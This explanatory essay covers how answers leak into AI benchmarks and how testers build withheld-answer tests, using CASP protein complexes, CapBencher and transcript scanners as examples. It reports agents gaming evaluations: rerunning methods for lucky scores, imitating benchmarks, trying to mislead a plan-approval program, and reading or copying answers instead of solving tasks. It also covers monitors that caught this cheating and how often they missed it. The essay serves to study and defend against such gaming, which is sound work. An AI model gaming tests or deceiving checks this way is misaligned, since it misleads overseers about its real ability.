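Transfer does sometimes work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gives a good example. It describes AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, that did alignment research, which tries to make models behave as their developers intend. The agents had to invent training methods for small open models that would reduce ten known failures, including deception, revealing private information, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

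For each failure, the agents had three to five benchmarks on which they could score their methods. The score for one benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that went from 0.60 to 0.80 would therefore get 0.5. An agent's overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, or zero if any benchmark failed to improve, so an agent couldn't do well by fixing only one benchmark. The researchers also rejected methods that noticeably damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

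Each failure also had one more benchmark that was hidden from the agents: their instructions didn't mention it, and the operating system blocked their access to its data. For all ten failures, the top method on the agents' leaderboard beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark. The gains also held on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations of up to five turns, the trained models behaved better for almost every failure.

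The hidden benchmark wasn't completely separate from the later tests, because the researchers used it to choose which one of the leading methods to try on the larger models and in the conversations. The conversations are the cleanest evidence, because the researchers didn't use them to select anything. Using a variety of benchmarks also seems to have mattered, since the result didn't generalise when agents optimised for a single one.

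Chen and colleagues used a monitoring model to check the records of all 1,601 attempts for cheating, and they excluded the 39 (2.4%) that it confirmed. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by luck. In 10 it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in 8 it tried to mislead the program that approved its plans (some attempts involved more than one of these). Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and that was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and they warn that a more determined agent might hide it better.

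Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes it look somewhat better than it is.

The training methods transferred to a benchmark, a kind of test and a size of model that the agents hadn't worked with. The agents' research skill didn't have to transfer in the same way, because for every failure they got a score after each attempt. Chen and colleagues don't claim that the results extend to open-ended research that is hard to judge, and they point out that when a failure is new or rare, there may be no benchmark for the agents to improve on. They also didn't test whether the gains survive extensive further training. On TASTE, where a model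 has to judge research proposals without seeing any results, most models did little better than guessing.

Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to what AI companies may want. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a behavioural audit, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is a striking result for about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to guide its work, so the result is weaker evidence of transfer than the main experiment.

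### Problems that nobody had solved

The best evidence that models can succeed without a key comes from mathematics in the second half of 2026. On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s, and OpenAI released another later that day. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. Their formulas are the same except that half the terms in the determinant have a minus sign. A computer can calculate the determinant quickly, but the conjecture says that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent.

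Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, explains that Anthropic's proof shows the number of operations for a grid with *n* rows must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power of a constant times (log *n*)^(4/3), which eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*. Most experts already expected the conjecture to be true, so a model could have guessed the conclusion, but it could hardly have guessed the proof. The best-known research programme on the problem relied on algebraic geometry, and Anthropic's proof uses essentially none, so the model wasn't just finishing an approach that experts had already laid out.

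Even the answer to the invariant subspace problem was in dispute. The problem asks whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself. Two preprints from 2023 claimed that the answer was yes. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a proof by Claude that the answer is no. A test that used those preprints as its answer key would have marked Claude's answer wrong.

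A proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the statement as written, so someone still has to check that the statement matches the original problem. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent rebuild that passed three checkers. The auditors also compared the formal statement with the original problem and found that it concerns the right kind of space. This mattered because mathematicians had already found counterexamples for a broader class of spaces in the 1980s.

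Experts can also be wrong about a result that nearly all of them expect. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain hard problems take to solve. The refutation made Aaronson slightly less confident in a related belief.

These are famous successes, so we also need to know how many attempts failed. In October, OpenAI released 722 papers that solved 372 open problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the success rate was about 9%. Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026) adds that none of the results brings mathematicians closer to settling P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer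 science.

There is also little sign that people steered the model towards the solutions. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that OpenAI said most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. But people did choose the problems, and a famous open problem is a precise question that mathematicians have often spent decades refining. Doctors and biologists seldom start with such a precise question.

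### Fields where nobody can check the answer quickly

These proofs refute the idea that language models can only repeat answers from their training data or prompts. They are less helpful for deciding whether to believe a model's explanation of a disease. Mathematicians don't need the transfer argument, because they can check the proof itself. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a proof from the October release that came with a Lean certificate, although apparently no human yet understood it. A mathematician can rely on that result without trusting the model or knowing its record.

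A 9% success rate would be much less useful without a way to check the answers. Suppose a model wrote a fluent answer to each of 4,000 open questions in biology and got 370 right. Those 370 answers might be very valuable, but nobody would know which they were. A biologist who picked an answer at random would have about a 9% chance of getting a correct one, and would have to run an experiment to find out whether it was. Yuan and colleagues' tests suggest that many of the 3,630 wrong answers could come with a plausible mechanism.

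How useful the evidence from mathematics is in other fields therefore depends a good deal on how hard it is to check answers there. In July 2026 an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomials that had been open since 1939. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that the result was announced on a Sunday afternoon and verified by the next morning. For Costa's question about how bacteria begin to exchange DNA, testing even one hypothesis would have taken many months. The alignment agents fell between these two cases, because their benchmarks gave them a quick but imperfect check.

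The reasoning that produced these proofs may also help in fields without a checker. Biologists, for example, also need to keep a long argument straight and abandon an approach that isn't working. But developers can use automatic marking to train a model on mathematics, which they can't easily do for theories about bacteria. It is hard to know how much of the skill carries over until someone tests the model on questions whose answers it couldn't have known.

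An inflated score doesn't indicate whether a model has the ability being tested. If a capable model and an incapable one would both score 95% with the answer in the prompt, then a score of 95% isn't evidence that a model is capable or that it isn't. The perfect PutnamBench scores, for instance, don't indicate whether those systems could have found the answers by themselves.

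## Building and checking tests that withhold the answer

Deleting the answer from a prompt is seldom enough to measure what a model can do unaided. Part of the answer may remain in a file name, an error message or the tester's choice of documents, and testers who already know the answer can easily miss it. It is safer to start from the claim the test is meant to support, decide what the model has to produce, and then check what information it has access to.

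### From the claim to a set of scores

One way to do this takes six steps:

1. Write the claim in one sentence, including what an ordinary user would supply.
2. List everything the solver can read or reach: instructions, question, documents, file names, error messages, tool results and feedback on its attempts.
3. Mark every entry that the solver would have to produce itself for the claim to be true.
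4. Make several versions of each item. The lowest level withholds every marked entry, and each higher level puts one back.
5. Run the same items at every level, with the same grader and the same number of attempts.
6. Publish the score for each level, labelled with what the solver received.

If the solver can search the web, the list in step 2 includes the web. Yang and colleagues entered 40 queries about 20 SWE-bench tasks into a search service, and for 35 of the queries, a page linked to the task appeared in the top ten results. Seven queries led directly to the accepted repair, and another 23 led to part of it. The check did not involve an agent, so it only shows what an agent with a search tool could have found. For material that the tester supplies, a string search like the one Canedo and Chethan now run will find literal copies of the answer, but someone still has to read the material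 to find paraphrases.

A model can take the levels in any order as long as each attempt starts in a fresh session, but people have to start with the least help because they can't forget a hint.

Testers should also choose the items, levels and exclusions before seeing any scores. Yang and colleagues matched and screened their bug reports without access to the models' answers, so they couldn't adjust the selection, even unconsciously, to favour a result.

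### A protein complex at three levels of disclosure

Protein research provides a real example of the whole procedure. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and several chains often fit together into a complex. Suppose the claim is that a system can predict the structure of a complex from the amino-acid sequences of its proteins. The list might look like this:

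| What the system could receive | Must the system produce it? |
|---|---|
| The sequence of each protein | No |
| Published structures of related proteins | No, because a biologist could look them up |
| How many copies of each protein the complex contains | Yes |
| Candidate structures made by another program | Yes |
| The structure measured in the laboratory | Yes, since this is the reference answer |

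The copy numbers are easy to overlook. One viral complex contains three copies of one protein and six of another, but neither number is given in the proteins' sequences.

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) is a competition held every two years in which research groups predict the structures of proteins and other large molecules before the laboratory results are public (CASP, 2026). Until 2024 the organisers always supplied the copy numbers, meaning how many copies of each molecule a complex contains. *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* explains that for some complexes in CASP16, that year's round, they released only the sequences at first and added the copy numbers two weeks later. This brought the test closer to real work, because biologists usually don't know the copy numbers in advance.

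Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, describe the three levels that resulted:

| Level | What the groups received | What a good prediction is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 0 | Sequences | Finding the copy numbers and the structure |
| Phase 1 | Sequences and copy numbers | Finding the structure once the copy numbers are known |
| Phase 2 | The same, plus typically 8,040 candidate structures | Choosing or improving a structure |

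The groups' first-choice predictions were notably better in Phase 1 than in Phase 0. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* shows why the copy numbers matter so much. The public server for AlphaFold 3, a leading structure predictor from Google DeepMind, ranked the right copy numbers first for only 14 of 41 targets (34%). The right numbers were among its five submissions for 54% of targets, but a biologist with an unsolved complex wouldn't know which of the five to believe.

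A rough calculation shows how much a Phase 1 score alone could overstate a system's ability to predict complexes from their sequences. Suppose a system finds the right copy numbers for 34% of complexes and predicts half of the structures well when given those numbers. Its published score would be 50%. If success at the two steps were independent, it would predict about 17% of complexes well from the sequences alone. The true figure would probably be higher, because a complex with well-studied relatives is easier at both steps, but it couldn't exceed 34% if a structure with the wrong number of copies counts as a failure.

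The 8,040 candidates made less difference. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* compared 28 of the stronger groups across phases and found that more than 60% improved with each addition, but more noticeably with the copy numbers. Many leading groups already generate large numbers of candidates themselves, so the supplied ones added little. Testers can't always predict which marked entries will matter, which is a good reason to put them back one at a time.

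Withholding information can also break the scoring. CASP's standard software pairs each chain in the true structure with its best match in the prediction and ignores any chains left over. That works if everyone has the same copy numbers, but groups that have to choose the numbers themselves could raise their scores by submitting too many copies. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote a new scoring method that compares the structures in both directions and keeps the lower result.

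Current AI agents show an even larger gap between levels. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested 12 of them on CASP16 targets, using a score that measures how closely the predicted shape matches the real one (100 is a perfect match). The best agent, which used Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 56.9 with access to databases of sequences and known structures, and 24.1 without them. The higher score is evidence of how well the agent could help a biologist, who has the same databases, while the lower score is evidence of what it can work out from a sequence alone. Even with the databases, the agents scored less than half as high as AlphaFold 3 on proteins with no similar structure to copy.

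### Controls for other explanations

A low disclosure level removes only the help that the tester knows about. The solver can still rely on memory or guesswork, so the test also needs control conditions.

| Control | What the tester does | Encouraging result | What that result rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question without evidence | Removes the documents, data or code | The score falls to the level of blind guessing | Memory or informed guessing as the main source of the score |
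| Scrambled evidence | Keeps the format and length but breaks the link with the answer | The score falls | Success that doesn't depend on what the evidence contains |
| Sound cases among faulty ones | Adds similar cases with no fault | Few false alarms | A habit of reporting a fault in everything |
| Renamed material | Replaces familiar names consistently | The score holds | Recall that depends on recognising a name |

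Solvers can sometimes answer test questions correctly by guessing. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, studied transcripts, the step-by-step records of what AI agents do during a test. One agent had to report which country had the highest value in a chart. It couldn't read the chart, but it noticed that the dataset covered only two countries and guessed Colombia. Other agents correctly reported a p-value as "<0.05" without finishing the analysis, presumably because scientific papers often contain that phrase. Testers could detect both shortcuts by asking the same questions without the evidence. They would need to ask for a best guess, because a model that declines to answer makes the guessing rate look lower than it is.

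Scrambling the evidence and removing it can give different results. Suppose a model scores 80% with the real evidence, 45% with none and 30% with scrambled evidence. The real evidence raises the score by 35 points over having none. Scrambled evidence lowers it by 15 points, which suggests that the model uses the evidence it is given but is poor at judging when that evidence is misleading.

Sound cases work best if they closely resemble the faulty ones, as the repaired FreeBSD function resembled the original. Unlike Semgrep's prompt, the test prompt also must not assume that a fault exists. It can ask whether the file contains one.

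In one transcript from Mohl and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.6 had to break into a program called D-Tale. It wrote that the program's secret key "is known to be 'Dtale'" and used that key to forge a login cookie, though it hadn't found the key anywhere in the test. The graders weren't sure whether this was a violation or a fair use of public knowledge. If the testers had changed the program's name and replaced the key with a random string, the model would have had to find the key.

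But names can also carry information that the model may fairly use. A function called "check_password" is easier to understand than one called "f17", so a model may score lower after renaming because it lost a useful clue, not because it had been reciting from memory. Yang and colleagues removed pull-request numbers, links and commit identifiers from their bug reports but had to keep the project's name, because the models had no access to the code and could name a file only if they already knew something about the project.

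The grader needs checking too, with both right and wrong answers, because a grader that never awards a mark would pass a check made only of wrong answers. Yang and colleagues also wrote a program to detect whether a model had reproduced a line from the accepted repair. They tried it on repairs for other bugs, and it correctly found no matches. Two people then read a sample of the models' responses and agreed that five reproduced part of the right repair, but the program had found only one of the five. Yang and colleagues declined to draw conclusions from the program's results.

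All four controls work even if the tester hasn't found a leak. The wrong-key test is useful once the tester has found one and wants to know how much the solver relies on it.

### Answers that the solver can't have seen

Even a careful control can't fully separate memory from reasoning if the answer was in the training data. A cleaner test uses answers the model had no opportunity to learn. Testers have four main sources of such answers, and each has drawbacks.

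Some answers don't exist until after the model's training ends. *FrontierMath Erdős* has 68 conjectures that were all open in August 2026, so a model trained before then can't have learned a proof of any of them. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time, so a full run can cost up to $20,400. The model has no internet access, only an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that GPT-6 Astra, one of the first five models tested, solved two of the conjectures, a score of 3%.

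A test this hard can't rank models that solve none of the conjectures, and it shrinks as solutions appear. By 29 October, people or models had solved 17 conjectures, which testers will have to drop for any model trained on the solutions, leaving 51. The benchmark also depends on Lean to check the proofs. In a field with no such checker, testers have to wait for experts to publish the answers and then show that a model trained on the field's literature couldn't have guessed them.

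Blind competitions use answers that exist but aren't public. For CASP17, which ran in 2026, PDBj, the Japanese arm of the Protein Data Bank, told laboratories to keep donated structures confidential until the modelling phase was over, which ruled out papers, preprints, database entries and conference talks. The independent assessors can't compete in the categories they judge. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that a joint team from Nankai University and China's National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including the prediction of copy numbers.

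Blind tests are probably the most convincing kind, but they depend on scientists willing to delay announcing their own results. CASP16 had only 40 complexes in its main phase, and the next opportunity comes two years later. A test is also blind only the first time it is used. When Zheng reused the CASP16 targets in 2026, the agents could in principle have learned about the structures in training, although their low scores without databases suggest they couldn't recite them.

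A private set is easier to reuse. The best-known example is probably the original FrontierMath, which has 338 problems written by mathematicians, all but 12 of them secret. But secrecy also hides mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that a June update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Outsiders had little chance of finding these errors because they couldn't read most of the questions. OpenAI, whose models are tested on the benchmark, paid for its development and has exclusive access to part of it, so that part isn't private from OpenAI.

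Keeping a test set private takes continuous effort. *QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on computer architecture, stores its answers in encrypted files and decrypts them only in memory. Its users must agree to grade with models that run on their own machines or through services that don't train on the data they receive. The organisers also hold back a sample of questions permanently, and a model must answer these before it can join the leaderboard.

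Researchers can also write a private set after the public one has leaked. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) did this in *Benchmark Inflation* for the misconceptions category of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat popular falsehoods. They wrote new questions without help from language models, then used four tests to check that the old and new sets were alike. For example, people tried to tell the old questions from the new ones, and models older than TruthfulQA had to score equally well on both sets. Some of the 20 models scored as much as 16 points higher on the public questions. Those models are now old, and the method takes so much skilled labour that researchers are unlikely to use it for many benchmarks.

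Testers who plant an answer they invented don't need to keep any fact about the world secret. To develop software that detects leaks, Mohl and colleagues put the accepted repair in an agent's hidden instructions and told the agent not to reveal it, so they knew for certain that the leak was there. The method is easy to repeat because a tester can generate a new secret for every run.

Planted answers may not resemble natural ones. Someone who plants a fault in a research proposal will choose one they can think of, and experts may still consider the resulting proposal sound. Some pairs of tampered machine-learning proposals, for instance, turned out to be invalid. Success with planted faults is therefore good evidence that a model didn't recite the answer, but weaker evidence that it will find the faults that occur in practice.

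### CapBencher: publishing one of several right answers

Testers can also build randomness into the answer key. In *CapBencher*, Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane (2026) propose giving each question several valid answers and publishing only one, picked at random. An arithmetic question might ask the solver to add or subtract 1 at random from the result. If the sum is 42, both 41 and 43 are valid, and the key contains one of them. Even a solver that gets every sum right has to guess which, so it can expect to score only 50%. With *L* equally likely answers per question, the ceiling on the expected score is 1/*L*.

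A score well above the ceiling is strong evidence that the solver has obtained the key. On a test of 100 questions with a ceiling of 50%, a perfect solver without the key would have less than a 5% chance of scoring 59 or higher. With 1,000 questions, the equivalent score is 527. This check requires no access to the model's training data or inner workings.

Ishida and colleagues deliberately trained several open models on the published answers, and the models' scores rose above the ceiling and stayed there. They also tested a less obvious kind of leak, in which a program repeatedly combined three models in different proportions and kept the combinations that scored best on a capped test. The program saw only the total scores, never the answers. The three models had scored between 39.9% and 41.0%, but the final combination scored 56.5%, above the ceiling of 50%. The program had gotten enough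 information about the key from the scores alone to inflate the result. The same can happen with a private test set if people can submit as often as they like.

The method is less sensitive to small leaks, especially for weak models. Suppose a model can solve a share *a* of the questions and has memorised a share *m* of the published answers. With two valid answers per question, and ignoring lucky mistakes, its expected score is

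*m* + (1 − *m*)*a*/2

A model that can solve 60% of the questions should score 30%. If it has memorised a fifth of the key, it scores 44%, which is still under the 50% ceiling and so gives no warning of a leak. A reader who doubled that score to estimate the model's true accuracy would get 88% instead of 60%. This model could memorise almost 29% of the key before reaching the ceiling, whereas a model that can solve 95% of the questions would reach it after memorising about 5%. Ishida and colleagues propose an additional check for such partial leaks, but it requires a trusted evaluator with some access to the true answers.

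CapBencher also can't detect the most basic leak in a prompt. If the question accidentally contains the true sum, 42, the solver still has to choose between 41 and 43. Its score may rise to 50% but won't exceed that ceiling.

The added randomness also makes scores less precise. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the standard deviation of the estimated accuracy rises from about 1.1 points to 2.7. This matters little when models differ by ten points, but it can obscure a difference of two.

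### Checking transcripts after the test

Some leaks become visible only when an agent uses them. People can look for these in the transcripts, but a single run may produce more text than anyone can read. Mohl and colleagues' study, from July 2026, tested whether language models can do the reading. They call such a model with its instructions a scanner, and they built scanners for four kinds of fault. The one that matters most here looks for access to the "ground truth", meaning the reference answer. It grades each transcript from 0 to 3:

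| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent doesn't appear able to reach the answer |
| 1 | The agent can reach material that the testers didn't intend, but it may not help |
| 2 | The agent can reach forbidden material, such as solution code, but that isn't enough to pass |
| 3 | The agent reaches the answer and passes because of it |

Grades of 2 and 3 count as violations. The clearest example of a 3 comes from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research by running its code. The task required GPT-5.4 to run three scripts and report the labels of the orange and blue lines in the final plot. GPT-5.4 opened the plotting script, found the labels "top_1 distances" and "top_2 distances" in the code, and did not run any of the scripts.

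Withholding the script would be a difficult way to fix this item, because anyone reproducing the research needs it. The testers could instead ask for something that isn't written in any file, such as a value the code has to calculate. They could also change the input data slightly so the published result is no longer the right answer.

On SWE-bench Verified, the scanners found that some bug reports described the accepted fix in full and that some agents had looked it up in the project's later history. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the accepted fix for a bug in Django, a program for building websites, and copied it exactly, including the programmer's explanatory comment. Deleting the later history, as the Claw-SWE-Bench researchers did, prevents agents from finding the fix there.

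### How far to trust the scanners

People checked 333 of the 1,081 transcripts scanned for access to the answer, and the researchers adjusted the results to represent the full set:

| Scanner | Violations it caught (sensitivity) | Clean transcripts it flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 16% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 5% | 62% |
| Either one | 0.75 | 20% | 37% |

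The GPT-5.4 scanner misses about three violations in ten, and most of its flags are wrong. It is still useful for choosing which transcripts to read, since reading only the flagged ones is much quicker than reading them all.

The sensitivity figures may be too high. The people who labelled these transcripts could see the scanners' output, which may have influenced their judgement, and they could easily have missed violations that neither scanner flagged. When people labelled an earlier set of transcripts without seeing the scanners' output, sensitivity was 0.53 for GPT-5.4 and 0.47 for Claude. Those transcripts came from a partly different group of benchmarks, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable.

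Imperfect readers can still rule out a high rate of violations if they read enough transcripts. Let *v* be the share of transcripts that contain a violation and *s* the share of violations that a reader catches. The chance of finding none in *n* transcripts is then

(1 − *vs*)ⁿ

Mohl and colleagues wanted 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of transcripts contained a violation. If people catch 80% of violations, they need to read about 75 transcripts and find no violations. A scanner that catches half needs about 120 transcripts. With Claude's measured sensitivity of 0.42, the same formula gives 142. These numbers hold only if the transcripts are independent and someone checks every flag. A 5% violation rate is also fairly high, and to rule out a rate of 1%, people would have to read more than 370 transcripts.

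A scanner can't detect problems that leave no trace in the transcript, including most faults in the scoring program and any answer that the agent had but never mentioned. When Mohl and colleagues planted the accepted repair in the hidden instructions, they removed those instructions before scanning, and the transcripts rarely showed clearly that the agent had the answer. Some agents ignored the repair, wrote their own and failed. Others were told to announce that they knew the answer, and the scanners nearly always caught them, but agents rarely announce real leaks. A clean set of transcripts is therefore better evidence that agents didn't openly use a leak than that no leak existed, so someone still has to inspect the prompts.

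Scanners also raise false alarms by flagging normal parts of a test. In Tau2-bench, where an agent talks with a simulated customer, the GPT-5.4 scanner flagged ordinary details in the conversation as leaked answers. The scanners also flagged almost every transcript from CVE-Bench, where the task is to break into a system and find hidden information.

Outsiders often can't do this kind of check on a private test. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes a project that tried never to store the questions from a restricted benchmark. But the models restated the questions in their reasoning, and a check before publication found 5,669 matches with the question text in 198 files. The researchers had to keep the transcripts under the same restrictions as the benchmark and publish only results derived from them.

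### When withholding goes too far

A tester can also withhold so much information that the question is no longer fair. One target in CASP16 was a long filament of a human protein. Phosphates trapped between the filament's repeating units may help hold them together, but the competitors didn't know about the phosphates, and none of them predicted the right arrangement. They may have failed as much because of the missing information as because of their methods. For another target, the organisers asked for eight copies of a protein whose natural assembly has 24, because the full assembly was too large for most groups to model.

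Vague instructions cause similar trouble. Some CORE-Bench items ask for the colour of a line and accept only "blue", so an agent that answers "light blue" fails. Others don't state how many digits to give. CORE-Bench also makes agents install the software each paper needs. This is realistic, but installation problems were by far the most common reason for failure at medium difficulty, so the score there depends more on installing old software than on reproducing research. An additional level with the software already installed would separate the two.

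Testers can look for such items by giving two experts exactly what the solver receives. If the experts reach different answers for good reasons, the question is ambiguous. An item may also have a faulty key if strong solvers fail it even at the highest level of disclosure, when they can see nearly everything. For a less-studied case, the experts may not know the answer either, but they can still judge whether the material is sufficient to reach one.

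Every additional level also requires more money and time. In CASP16, only 28 of the 40 complexes went through the phase without copy numbers, partly because the laboratories couldn't always delay publication long enough. For a model run at the limits in *FrontierMath Erdős*, each extra level would cost up to another $20,400. A tester who can't afford to run the full set at every level could run it at one and use a random sample at the others. A sample of 100 items has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so it can detect a drop like the one from 56.9 to 24.1, but not a leak that raises scores by two or three points.
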